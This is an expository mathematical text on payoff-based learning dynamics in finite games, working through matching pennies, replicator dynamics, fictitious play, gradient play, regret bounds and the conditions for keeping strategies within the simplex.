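# Payoff-Based Learning Dynamics in Finite Games

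## Finite games and what a player can observe

Payoff-based learning dynamics are procedures by which a player in a repeated game adjusts its behaviour using only the payoffs it receives. The player needs no description of the game and doesn't need to know what the other players want. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists all study these procedures as part of the theory of learning in games. The central question is what happens when several such players learn at once, so that each one's payoffs change as the others learn. In some games play settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and in others it circles indefinitely. The outcome depends on the game, the learning rule and how much each player can observe. The best-known learning rule is replicator dynamics, which shifts probability towards actions that currently earn more than the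 player's average.

### Strategies and payoff vectors

A finite game in normal form consists of a finite number $n$ of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously. Player $i$ has $k_i$ actions and receives $r_i(a)$ when the players choose the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$.

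Player $i$ may randomise by using a mixed strategy $x_i$, which is a list of $k_i$ nonnegative numbers that sum to 1 and give the probability of each action. The set of all such lists is the simplex, $\Delta(k_i)$. With two actions the simplex is a line segment from "always the first" to "always the second", and with three it is a triangle. The corners are the pure strategies, which put all the probability on one action. Strategies in the interior give every action positive probability.

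When everyone randomises, player $i$ cares about the expected payoff, the average of $r_i$ over all joint choices, each weighted by how likely it is:

$$R_i(x) = \sum_{a} \Big( \prod_{j} x_j(a_j) \Big)\, r_i(a).$$

Here $x_j(a_j)$ is the probability that player $j$ picks $a_j$. The probabilities multiply because each player draws its action independently of the others.

This sum becomes far more useful once the terms are grouped by player $i$'s own action. Fix an action $\kappa$ and average over what the others might do:

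$$P_{i\kappa}(x_{-i}) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big( \prod_{j \neq i} x_j(a_j) \Big)\, r_i(\kappa, a_{-i}).$$

The subscript $-i$ means "everyone except $i$". The number $P_{i\kappa}$ is what player $i$ would earn on average by playing $\kappa$ for certain. Stack these numbers, one per action, and the result is the payoff vector $P_i(x_{-i})$, in the notation of Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. Player $i$ plays $\kappa$ with probability $x_i(\kappa)$, so the expected payoff is

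$$R_i(x_i, x_{-i}) = \sum_{\kappa} x_i(\kappa)\, P_{i\kappa}(x_{-i}) = x_i^{\mathsf T} P_i(x_{-i}),$$

the inner product of the player's strategy with its payoff vector.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a prisoner's dilemma in which the row player gets 3 if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. If the row player cooperates half the time and the column player a quarter of the time, the paper's sum over the four cells gives the row player an expected payoff of 1.375. The payoff vector gives the same result more quickly. Cooperating earns $0.25 \cdot 3 + 0.75 \cdot 0 = 0.75$ and defecting earns $0.25 \cdot 5 + 0.75 \cdot 1 = 2$, and the average of the two is 1.375.

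Almost everything later relies on the fact that a player's payoff vector depends only on the other players' strategies. The player's expected payoff is the inner product of its strategy and this vector, which is an average of the vector's entries with weights the player chooses. This average cannot exceed the largest entry, so some pure strategy is always a best response.

### Three notions of equilibrium

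A profile $x^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $x_i$,

$$R_i(x_i^*, x_{-i}^*) \ge R_i(x_i, x_{-i}^*).$$

In a Nash equilibrium, each player puts probability only on actions with the largest entry in their payoff vector. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium, although players may have to randomise.

An equilibrium is strict when every player's payoff vector has a single largest entry. Each player must then play that action with probability 1, so a strict equilibrium consists of pure strategies, and any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is strict because the payoff vector against a defector is $(0, 1)$, which makes defecting the only best response.

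At the opposite extreme is the completely mixed equilibrium, in which every player gives every action positive probability. There all of a player's actions must earn exactly the same. Suppose one of them earned less than another. The player could move a little probability from the worse action to the better one, which would raise the weighted average, and so the profile would not have been an equilibrium. Since every action is in use, the argument reaches every entry of the vector, and

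$$P_i(x_{-i}^*) = \alpha_i \mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones and $\alpha_i$ is the common payoff. (Many equilibria lie between the two extremes, with some actions in use and others not. The same argument then covers only the actions in use.)

Completely mixed equilibria are awkward for any theory of learning. A player facing the flat payoff vector $\alpha_i \mathbf{1}$ does equally well with any strategy, but the equilibrium requires it to play one particular mixture because that mixture keeps the *other* players indifferent. Toonsi and Shamma ask why a player would settle on precisely that mixture when it has no access to the payoffs that determine it.

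### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest game with this difficulty. Two players each show heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match, and otherwise the column player wins. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in each cell sum to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. No combination of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in each cell the loser would do better by turning its coin over. If the loser switches each time, play passes through all four cells and returns to the start.

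If the column player shows heads with probability $q$, showing heads earns the row player $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ on average, and showing tails earns the negative of that. The row player's payoff vector is therefore $(2q - 1,\ 1 - 2q)$, which is $(0.4, -0.4)$ at $q = 0.7$. Against this $q$, a row player who shows heads with probability $p$ expects $0.4p - 0.4(1-p) = 0.8p - 0.4$, which is zero at $p = 1/2$ and has its maximum, 0.4, at $p = 1$.

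By the same reasoning, the column player's payoff vector is $(1 - 2p,\ 2p - 1)$. Both players' vectors are zero when $p = q = 1/2$, so every strategy earns each player zero and this is a completely mixed equilibrium. It is also the only equilibrium. If $q > 1/2$, the row player would have to show heads for certain, and the column player's only best response would be tails, which contradicts $q > 1/2$. The case $q < 1/2$ fails in the same way, so $q = 1/2$, and swapping the roles gives $p = 1/2$.

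Slightly off the equilibrium, at $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$, the column player is playing the wrong mixture, but its payoff vector is $(0, 0)$ and gives it no reason to change. Only the row player, which is already at its equilibrium strategy, gets a higher payoff from one action than from the other. If the row player shifts towards that action, it leaves its equilibrium strategy. The column player's payoff from heads then becomes negative, which gives it its first reason to correct its mixture.

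### Four levels of information

Anyone who knows the payoff table of matching pennies can find its equilibrium by hand. Learning rules matter when a player lacks part of that information, and researchers have made different assumptions about what the player can observe. One round is enough to compare these assumptions. Suppose the row player chooses by tossing a fair coin and the column player shows heads with probability 0.7. In this round, the row player shows tails and the column player shows heads, so the row player loses 1.

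| What the rule may use | What the row player has to work with |
|---|---|
| All payoff functions | Both players' payoffs in all four cells, and the column player's strategy (0.7, 0.3) |
| Own payoff function and the others' strategies | Its own payoffs in all four cells, and (0.7, 0.3) |
| The payoff vector alone | (0.4, −0.4) |
| The realised payoff alone | It showed tails and received −1 |

Learning is easy when every player knows all the payoff functions. For a game with a single equilibrium $\bar{x}$, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, give the rule $\dot{x} = \bar{x} - x$, under which players compute $\bar{x}$ and move straight towards it. This converges from any starting point, but each player must know the other players' payoff functions to compute $\bar{x}$.

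Under Hart and Mas-Colell's uncoupled rules, the change in player $i$'s strategy can depend on everyone's current strategies and on player $i$'s own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. So if player $i$ has the same payoff function in two different games, it must move in the same way in both whenever the current strategies are the same. This restriction is practical, since what other people do is much easier to observe than why they do it. The player still knows a lot, because it has its complete payoff function and can work out what it would earn in situations that have never come up. Even so, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that uncoupled rules with no memory beyond the current strategies cannot guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium.

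The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) distinguish two versions of what players observe: after every round, each player learns either the other's mixed strategy or only the action drawn from it. In the round above, a player would see (0.7, 0.3) in the first version and heads in the second.

Matching pennies also shows a limitation in the definition of uncoupledness. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's payoffs are one's own with the sign reversed, so a player who knows its own payoff function and knows the game is zero-sum also knows the opponent's payoff function. Tsuchiya (2025) points out in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* that uncoupledness then imposes no restriction. In matching pennies, such a player can compute the equilibrium strategy and play each action with probability one half.

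In zero-sum games, the restriction is meaningful only if the player doesn't know its own payoff function either. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim call the resulting dynamics strongly uncoupled in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games*. After each round, the player sees what each of its actions would have earned against the opponent's strategy, but it knows neither the payoff table nor how many actions the opponent has. For example, the vector $(0.4, -0.4)$ arises in matching pennies against an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time, and also in a version with stakes of 0.4 against an opponent who always shows heads. A player who sees only the vector must respond identically in both situations, though it could tell them apart if it knew the opponent's strategy and its own payoff table.

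Daskalakis and colleagues also limit memory, because players with unlimited storage could agree on a protocol for reconstructing the game, solve it privately and stop learning. For example, suppose the column player plays heads for certain in one round and tails for certain in the next. The row player then observes the payoff vectors $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which are the two columns of its payoff table. So restricting players to payoff vectors is fully effective only with some restriction on what a rule may store and compute.

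The most austere setting leaves the player with one number per round, the payoff of the action it actually took. Formally, as *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) writes it, the strategy at time $t$ is a function of the player's own past actions and payoffs and of nothing else:

$$p_i(t) = F_i\big(\{a_i(\tau),\, U_i(a(\tau))\}_{\tau=1}^{t-1}\big),$$

where $p_i(t)$ is the player's mixed strategy and $U_i$ its payoff. Machine-learning researchers call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who faces a row of slot machines and sees only what the chosen machine pays. The row player in the example knows that tails paid −1. It does not know that heads would have paid 1, and the −1 is itself a matter of luck: against this opponent tails pays −1 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3, an average of −0.4. One round therefore gives the player one noisy reading of one entry of the payoff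 vector.

Which setting is realistic depends on the application. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) contrasts commuters, who can use a navigation app to check how long another route would have taken, with bidders in online advertising, who have no clear way to estimate what a different bid would have earned. The commuters see a slightly different payoff vector, computed against the actions the others actually took. In the example that would be $(1, -1)$, because the column player's coin came up heads. Over many rounds at the same strategy, such vectors average out to $(0.4, -0.4)$.

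The four levels omit at least one common arrangement, in which a player sees both its realised payoff and the opponent's action. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this informed feedback, and uses uninformed feedback for the case where the player sees only its payoff. It criticises earlier work for rarely distinguishing the two. The difference can matter a good deal. In matching pennies, an informed player learns one entry of its payoff table each time a new combination of actions comes up. After seeing all four combinations, it knows its full payoff function, which an uninformed player never learns.

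### Two meanings of "payoff-based"

Papers use inconsistent terms for the last two levels, and "payoff-based" has two established meanings. Toonsi and Shamma call a rule payoff-based if it responds to the payoff vector, and they treat realised payoffs separately as the bandit setting. Giannou and colleagues use "payoff-based" for bandit feedback and call feedback of the payoff vector "oracle-based". Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, likewise reserves "payoff-based" for rules that use only a player's own actions and realised payoffs.

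"Radically uncoupled" is also used inconsistently. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, introduced it for rules that ignore the opponent's actions and payoffs and respond only to the payoffs a player has received. Their subtitle describes this as learning "without knowing you have an opponent". Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright (2024), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Best-Response Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Matrix Games*, use the term in the same sense, but Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, use it for rules driven by the payoff vector. Ito and colleagues note that some recent machine-learning papers use even "uncoupled" to mean that a player cannot see the opponent's actions, although Hart and Mas-Colell expressly allowed players to see them.

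"Completely uncoupled" has been used more consistently than "payoff-based". Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, used it for players who know only their own action set and their own past actions and payoffs, and Talebi and *On the Fragility of Efficiency* use it the same way. "Payoff-based" is clear only if the writer states each time which signal the rule receives.

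A theorem that assumes players observe full payoff vectors may not hold when they observe only their realised payoffs. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a method that makes players' current strategies converge in zero-sum games where, under ordinary rules, only their averages over past play would converge. The players play running averages of their strategies. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, each player can use the payoff vectors it observes to calculate those it would have observed without the averaging. A player that observes only one realised payoff per round cannot do this, so the method needs an additional procedure to estimate the payoff vector first.

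## Writing a learning rule as a map from payoffs to strategies

A player that observes only its payoffs cannot tell where they come from. They might depend on opponents, on the weather or on a recording. Toonsi and Shamma build this ignorance into the definition of a learning rule. They treat the rule as an open dynamical system, meaning one that takes an input from outside, and write it for player $i$ as

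$$\dot{x}_i = f_i(x_i, p_i).$$

The dot denotes a rate of change over time. The payoff stream $p_i(t)$ gives one number per action at each moment, and $f_i$ maps the current strategy and payoffs to a direction of movement. Continuous time approximates a long series of small adjustments. The function $f_i$ must keep the strategy in the simplex for any payoffs.

Nothing in this equation refers to a game. When the player joins one, the outside signal becomes its payoff vector:

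$$p_i(t) = P_i(x_{-i}(t)).$$

The other players' strategies now determine $p_i$, and player $i$'s strategy in turn affects the other players' payoffs. This feedback loop does not change the function $f_i$. A rule of this form is standard-order because it stores only the current strategy.

### Replicator dynamics from accumulated payoffs

Suppose a player keeps a score for each action and adds that action's payoff to it as time passes, so that $\dot{s} = p$ (the index $i$ is unnecessary with only one player in view). Each score is then the total the action would have earned so far, plus a starting value. The player converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

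$$x_\kappa = \sigma_\kappa(s) = \frac{e^{s_\kappa}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

For example, softmax turns scores of 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. Scores of 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

Replicator dynamics follow in two steps. Taking logarithms gives

$$\ln x_\kappa = s_\kappa - \ln \sum_j e^{s_j},$$

and differentiating both sides, with $\dot{s}_j = p_j$, gives

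$$\frac{\dot{x}_\kappa}{x_\kappa} = p_\kappa - \sum_j x_j p_j, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \dot{x}_\kappa = x_\kappa \left( p_\kappa - x^{\mathsf T} p \right).$$

The sum $x^{\mathsf T} p$ is the player's average payoff. An action's probability changes at a rate proportional to both its current value and the difference between the action's payoff and this average. With two actions, the rule simplifies to $\dot{x}_1 = x_1 (1 - x_1)(p_1 - p_2)$.

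In matching pennies, where the row player shows heads with probability $p$ and the column player with probability $q$, connecting two copies of this rule gives

$$\dot{p} = p(1-p)(4q - 2), \qquad \dot{q} = q(1-q)(2 - 4p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$, the row player's probability of heads rises at a rate of 0.2 and the column player's doesn't change.

Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma (2025), in *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games*, derive softmax from an optimisation problem. At each moment the player picks the strategy $y$ that maximises $y^{\mathsf T} s - \sum_j y_j \ln y_j$. The first term rewards putting probability on actions with high scores, and the second rewards spreading it evenly. Without the second term, the player would put all probability on the highest-scoring action and switch abruptly whenever another action overtook it. Machine-learning researchers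 call this scheme follow-the-regularised-leader, and they call its discrete-time version with softmax multiplicative weights.

### Three other rules

Smooth fictitious play has no running total. The player moves towards the softmax of its current payoffs:

$$\dot{x} = \sigma(p/T) - x.$$

The temperature is $T > 0$. When $T$ is near zero, the target puts almost all its probability on the best action, and when $T$ is high, the target is close to uniform. The rule's name comes from fictitious play, an older procedure in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the others' past actions.

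Projected gradient play treats learning as hill climbing. The player's expected payoff is $x^{\mathsf T} p$, whose gradient with respect to $x$ is simply $p$, so the steepest way up is to add $p$ to the strategy. The result $x + p$ is usually not a probability distribution. The player therefore finds the nearest point of the simplex, written $\Pi[x + p]$, and moves towards it:

$$\dot{x} = \Pi[x + p] - x.$$

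This is the target form of the rule. A related form, direct projection, projects the velocity instead of the destination, so the player moves along $p$ as far as the simplex allows. The two forms behave differently, so a theorem about one may not hold for the other.

The last rule resembles replicator dynamics with a fading memory. Gao and Pavel (2018), in *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games*, call it exponentially discounted learning. With their learning rate set to 1, it is

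$$\dot{s} = p - s, \qquad x = \sigma(s/T).$$

Each score is now a weighted average of past payoffs, in which a payoff from one unit of time ago counts about 37% as much as a current one. Gao and Pavel connect the rule to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value. The equation above describes the mean dynamics of a version of Q-learning, which is its expected motion when the random steps are small.

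This rule stores scores instead of a strategy, so it isn't yet in the form $f(x, p)$. But softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores, which means that $T \ln x$ can stand in for $s$. Repeating the derivation of replicator dynamics with this substitution gives

$$\dot{x}_\kappa = x_\kappa \Big[ \Big( \tfrac{p_\kappa}{T} - \ln x_\kappa \Big) - \sum_j x_j \Big( \tfrac{p_j}{T} - \ln x_j \Big) \Big].$$

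At $T = 1$ this is replicator dynamics with a bonus of $-\ln x_\kappa$ added to each payoff. The bonus is large for rarely used actions, so forgetting the past has the same effect as rewarding the player for using all its actions.

### Nash stationarity

A basic requirement for a learning rule is Nash stationarity, which means that its interior rest points in a game are exactly the game's interior Nash equilibria. Replicator dynamics have this property. If every $x_\kappa$ is positive, $\dot{x}$ is zero exactly when all of a player's actions earn the same payoff. An interior profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when this holds for every player.

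Projected gradient play also has the property, even on the boundary of the simplex. The rule stops when $x$ is the closest point of the simplex to $x + p$, which happens exactly when no move from $x$ within the simplex has a positive component along $p$. No other strategy then earns more under the payoffs $p$, so $x$ is a best response.

Smooth fictitious play and discounted scores lack Nash stationarity, and a variant of matching pennies shows why. If the row player's prize for matching on heads rises from 1 to 3 and all other payoffs stay the same, the row player's payoff vector becomes $(4q - 1,\ 1 - 2q)$ and the equilibrium moves to $p = 1/2$, $q = 1/3$. The column player's payoff vector at this equilibrium is $(0, 0)$. Replicator dynamics leave the column player's probability of heads at one third, but smooth fictitious play moves it towards one half, because the softmax of a vector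 with equal entries is uniform at any temperature. At $T = 0.5$, the only rest point of smooth fictitious play is at about $p = 0.57$, $q = 0.36$.

At such a point, which economists call a logit equilibrium, each player's strategy is the softmax of its own payoff vector. Discounted scores have the same rest points, because $\dot{s} = 0$ implies $s = p$. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, prove that an interior Nash equilibrium is a rest point of discounted scores only if it is uniform. Their proof is for a single large population, in which the share of agents using each action replaces its probability. Ordinary matching pennies doesn't reveal this mismatch between Nash equilibria and rest points, because its equilibrium is uniform.

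The same work shows that a logit equilibrium with $k$ actions falls short of a best response by at most $T \ln k$, which is about 0.35 for two actions at $T = 0.5$. Lowering the temperature $T$ reduces this bound, but it can also violate the condition used to prove that the rest point is stable. A designer who wants discounted scores to settle may therefore have to accept an equilibrium slightly different from the Nash equilibrium.

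Replicator dynamics can get stuck at the edge of the simplex. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate with certainty keep cooperating, although each faces the payoff vector $(3, 5)$ and would gain by defecting. This happens because the probability of defection grows in proportion to its current value, which is zero. Projected gradient play moves both players to certain defection in one step, since the nearest point of the simplex to $(1, 0) + (3, 5)$ is $(0, 1)$.

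A small change to replicator dynamics can make its rest points exactly the Nash equilibria, including on the boundary. Sandholm (2009), in *Pairwise Comparison Dynamics and Evolutionary Foundations for Nash Equilibrium*, studies rules with this property, under which an agent picks a candidate action at random and may switch to it only if it has a higher payoff than the current one. Sandholm also shows how to modify imitative rules such as replicator dynamics so that they have the property without needing more information. Jeng and Martins (2026), in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, give an example that adds a pairwise comparison rule to replicator dynamics with a weight of 0.01. The combined rule stays close to replicator dynamics but lets agents adopt an action that nobody is using.

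### One payoff stream, four paths

The rules also differ in how they change the player's strategy over time. Suppose the payoff vector is constant at $(1, 0)$ and the player starts with probability 0.2 on action 1. For each rule, we can solve by hand for $x_1$, the probability of action 1, at time 2.

Under replicator dynamics, the logarithm of the odds $x_1/x_2$ grows at the rate $p_1 - p_2 = 1$. The odds start at $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and reach $0.25\,e^2 \approx 1.85$ at time 2, so $x_1 \approx 1.85/2.85 \approx 0.65$.

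Smooth fictitious play at temperature 0.5 has the fixed target $e^2/(e^2 + 1) \approx 0.881$. The initial gap of 0.681 shrinks by the factor $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, which leaves $x_1 \approx 0.881 - 0.092 \approx 0.79$.

Projected gradient play goes through two phases. At the start $x + p = (1.2, 0.8)$, so the target is the nearest point of the simplex, $(0.7, 0.3)$. The target's first coordinate stays 0.5 above $x_1$ as the player moves, so $x_1$ rises at the constant rate 0.5 and reaches 0.5 at time 0.6. From then on the target is the corner $(1, 0)$, and the distance to it decays exponentially for the remaining 1.4 units of time. This gives $x_1 = 1 - 0.5\,e^{-1.4} \approx 0.88$ at time 2. Under direct projection, $x_1$ would keep rising at the rate 0.5 and the player would reach the corner at time 1.6.

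For discounted scores at temperature 0.5, the difference $d$ between the two scores obeys $\dot{d} = 1 - d$. A starting probability of 0.2 corresponds to $d = 0.5 \ln 0.25 \approx -0.69$. By time 2, $d$ has risen to about 0.77, which softmax maps to $x_1 \approx 0.82$.

The rules differ far more when the payoffs change. In the last column, the payoffs stay at $(1, 0)$ until time 20 and then swap to $(0, 1)$, and each entry shows how long after the swap the rule takes to bring $x_1$ back down to one half.

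| Rule | $x_1$ at time 2 | Long-run $x_1$ if payoffs never change | Time to return to 0.5 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics | 0.65 | 1 | 18.6 |
| Smooth fictitious play, $T = 0.5$ | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| Projected gradient play | 0.88 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Discounted scores, $T = 0.5$ | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.7 |

Replicator dynamics are slow to switch to action 2 because action 1 has built up a log-odds lead of 18.6, all of which action 2's payoff advantage must erase. The two softmax-based rules with forgetting switch quickly, but they never assign the better action a probability above 0.88, however long it remains better.

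The figures for time 2 are not a ranking of the rules, since each rule has its own time scale. Multiplying the payoffs by 100 makes replicator dynamics a hundred times faster, but it barely changes projected gradient play, because the target there is the corner from the start. Under projected gradient play, $x_1$ at time 2 rises only from 0.88 to 0.89.

### The case for leaving out the game

The best argument for rules of this kind is that agents often have different owners. Abdelraouf and Shamma (2026), in *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?*, motivate their work with autonomous AI agents that learn alongside one another after deployment. A company cannot make its bidding software depend on a rival's objective, which the rival has good reason to keep secret and may change at any time. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, call uncoupledness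 a "natural informational restriction". A rule in open form is uncoupled by construction, since $f_i$ does not take any player's payoff function as an argument, not even player $i$'s own. The rule therefore needs no rewriting when a new competitor arrives. The argument is weaker for a fleet of warehouse robots with a single owner, who could give every robot all the objectives and have them compute an equilibrium directly.

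We can also test a rule in open form before specifying a game. Toonsi and Shamma propose testing for the asymptotic best-response property, which requires that if the payoffs converge to a constant vector, the player's earnings approach the best that vector allows. Replicator dynamics (from an interior start) and projected gradient play have this property, but smooth fictitious play with a positive temperature does not, as the 0.88 in the table shows.

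Regret, the amount a player would have gained by always playing its best fixed action, gives a more demanding test, because it allows the payoffs to keep changing. For replicator dynamics the calculation takes one line. The rule states that $p_\kappa - x^{\mathsf T} p$ is the rate of change of $\ln x_\kappa$, so the regret for not having always played action $\kappa$ up to time $t$ is

$$\int_0^t \left( p_\kappa - x^{\mathsf T} p \right) d\tau = \ln x_\kappa(t) - \ln x_\kappa(0) \le \ln \frac{1}{x_\kappa(0)}.$$

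A player who starts with probability 0.2 on an action has regret of at most $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ for not always playing it, whatever the payoffs and however long the play. Abdelraouf and Shamma report that discounted scores and the target form of gradient play have no such bound, whereas Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma prove that direct projection does. On the stream $(\sin t,\ 0.5)$, the target form earned about 0.467 per unit of time, while always playing action 2 would have earned 0.5, so its regret grows without limit.

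Low regret doesn't guarantee a high payoff. On the stream $(\sin t,\ -\sin t)$, Abdelraouf and Shamma find that replicator dynamics earn an average payoff of exactly zero and the target form does better. They also find that adding a short-term forecast of payoffs to replicator dynamics gives a rule that earns at least as much as the ordinary version in the long run, on every payoff stream. Comparing rules across all payoff streams is only possible when the definition of a rule doesn't include the game.

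Tests of this sort apply to games only if they cover the payoff streams that learning opponents could generate. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct only while their strategies stay fixed. Passing a test on constant payoffs therefore guarantees little in a game where the other agents are learning. The regret bound still applies there because it holds for every payoff stream.

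Players' rules interact only through payoffs, so players in the same game can use different rules. One player can use replicator dynamics while another uses projected gradient play, without changing either equation. Toonsi and Shamma prove that any such mixture meets the conditions of their theorem on stabilising completely mixed equilibria with added memory. Jeng and Martins prove convergence without knowing which rule the agents use. They require that the population's strategy distribution stay fixed if and only if it is a best response to the current payoff vector, and that it otherwise move in a direction that raises the average payoff at that vector. Any rule that meets both conditions leads to the set of Nash equilibria in potential games, where a single function tracks the gains from every change of strategy. The guarantee also covers some payoffs that depend on past play.

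Engineers have long analysed loops by studying the parts separately, and the open form makes this possible for learning. Fox and Shamma (2013), in *Population Games, Stable Games, and Passivity*, brought in the idea of passivity, which originally described physical components that cannot release more energy than they have received. Connecting two passive systems in a negative feedback loop gives a stable whole. In a contractive game, when the population shifts towards some actions, the payoffs of those actions tend to fall relative to the others, or at least not to rise:

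$$(x - y)^{\mathsf T} \big( F(x) - F(y) \big) \le 0 \quad \text{for all strategies } x \text{ and } y,$$

where $F(x)$ is the payoff vector when the population plays $x$. Such games supply the passive half of the loop. The other half is the learning rule, and the form of passivity it needs is closely tied to finite regret. Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma show that rules with finite regret converge to the unique Nash equilibrium whenever the inequality is strict for $x \ne y$. A calculation that never mentions a game thus gives a convergence guarantee for a whole class of games. Matching pennies lies just outside this class, because in a zero-sum game the corresponding sum over both players is always exactly zero.

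### Players who know more than their payoffs

Many real agents know more than these rules use. A firm usually knows its own profit function and can often watch what its competitors do. Ignoring such knowledge can slow learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who knows its own payoff table can defect immediately, because defecting always gives a higher payoff. A replicator player who starts with probability 0.2 on defection takes between 0.7 and 1.4 units of time to reach one half, depending on what its opponent does.

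But a player generally can't work out its own mixed equilibrium strategy from its own payoffs alone. In the variant of matching pennies with the prize of 3, the change in the *row* player's payoff moved the *column* player's equilibrium strategy from one half to one third and left the row player's own at one half. The row player can therefore use its payoff table to find the column player's equilibrium strategy, but not its own. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) makes the same observation about the game that Hart and Mas-Colell used for their impossibility theorem, in which each player knows one parameter of the game but its equilibrium strategy equals a parameter known only to another player. Their theorem already allows players to know their own payoffs, so this knowledge doesn't remove the obstacle, except in special cases such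 as two-player zero-sum games.

A player who knows its own payoff function and the others' strategies can calculate its payoff vector and use it in any of the four equations, so convergence results for these payoff-based rules also apply to better-informed players. The assumption that players have the payoff vector at all is more questionable, since many real agents lack the information these rules require. Gao and Pavel note that running discounted scores step by step in a game requires perfect monitoring of the other players' mixed strategies, unless the player can estimate its actions' payoffs in some other way.

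## Keeping the strategy a valid probability distribution

A learning rule must keep the strategy in the simplex whatever the payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma assume this property, called simplex invariance, but anyone who proposes a new rule has to prove it.

### Two conditions on the velocity

A strategy stops being a probability distribution if its entries no longer sum to 1 or if one of them becomes negative. The rule $\dot{x} = f(x, p)$ avoids both if

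$$\sum_\kappa f_\kappa(x, p) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_\kappa(x, p) \ge 0 \ \text{ whenever } x_\kappa = 0.$$

The sum condition keeps the total probability at 1, and the boundary condition keeps each action's probability from falling below zero. Since the probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1, none can exceed 1. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Riemannian game dynamics*, call the set of velocities that meet both conditions the tangent cone of the simplex at $x$. In the interior, only the sum condition applies.

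Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 that conditions of this kind determine whether a path can stay in a closed set. As Reynaud, Maghenem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nagumo Theorem For Constrained Differential Inclusions*, if $f$ is merely continuous, the theorem guarantees only that at least one solution from each starting point stays in the set. For example, the rule $\dot{x}_1 = -\sqrt{|x_1|}$, $\dot{x}_2 = \sqrt{|x_1|}$ satisfies both conditions because the velocity is zero at $x_1 = 0$. A player at $(0, 1)$ can stay there forever, but $x_1 = -t^2/4$ solves the same equation and leaves the simplex at once.

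The usual remedy is to require $f$ to be Lipschitz continuous in $x$, which means that the velocities at two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the points. The square root violates this at zero, where its slope is infinite. If $f$ is Lipschitz and satisfies both conditions, exactly one solution begins at each starting point, and it remains in the simplex for all time. *Technical supplement to “Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics”* (Sandholm, 2013) states this result for any closed, bounded and convex set.

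A learning rule also has an outside input, the payoff stream. Livesay (2025), in *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, gives the version of Nagumo's theorem that covers this case. Its conditions must hold for every value the input can take, so checking them only at the starting time is not enough. In Livesay's example, $\dot{x} = 1 - t$ on the nonnegative numbers, a state starting at $x = 0$ rises until time 1, then falls, and is negative after time 2.

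For the simplex, the proof is short. Outside the simplex, redefine the velocity at $x$ to be $f(y, p)$, where $y = \Pi[x]$ is the nearest point of the simplex. This changes nothing inside. Half the squared distance from $x$ to the simplex then changes at the rate $(x - y)^{\mathsf T} f(y, p)$. Projecting onto the simplex means subtracting a common number $\tau$ from every entry and replacing negative results with zero. So $x_\kappa - y_\kappa$ equals $\tau$ where $y_\kappa > 0$ and is at most $\tau$ where $y_\kappa = 0$, which gives

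$$(x - y)^{\mathsf T} f(y, p) \ \le\ \tau \sum_\kappa f_\kappa(y, p) \ =\ 0.$$

The inequality uses the boundary condition, and the equality uses the sum condition. The distance therefore never grows, so a path that starts at distance zero stays there. Such a path also solves the original equation, and it is the only solution if solutions are unique.

### Checking the rules

Under replicator dynamics the velocities sum to $x^{\mathsf T}p - (x^{\mathsf T}p)\sum_\kappa x_\kappa$, which is zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The boundary condition holds because every velocity has $x_\kappa$ as a factor. The formula is a polynomial, so it is Lipschitz as long as the payoffs are bounded.

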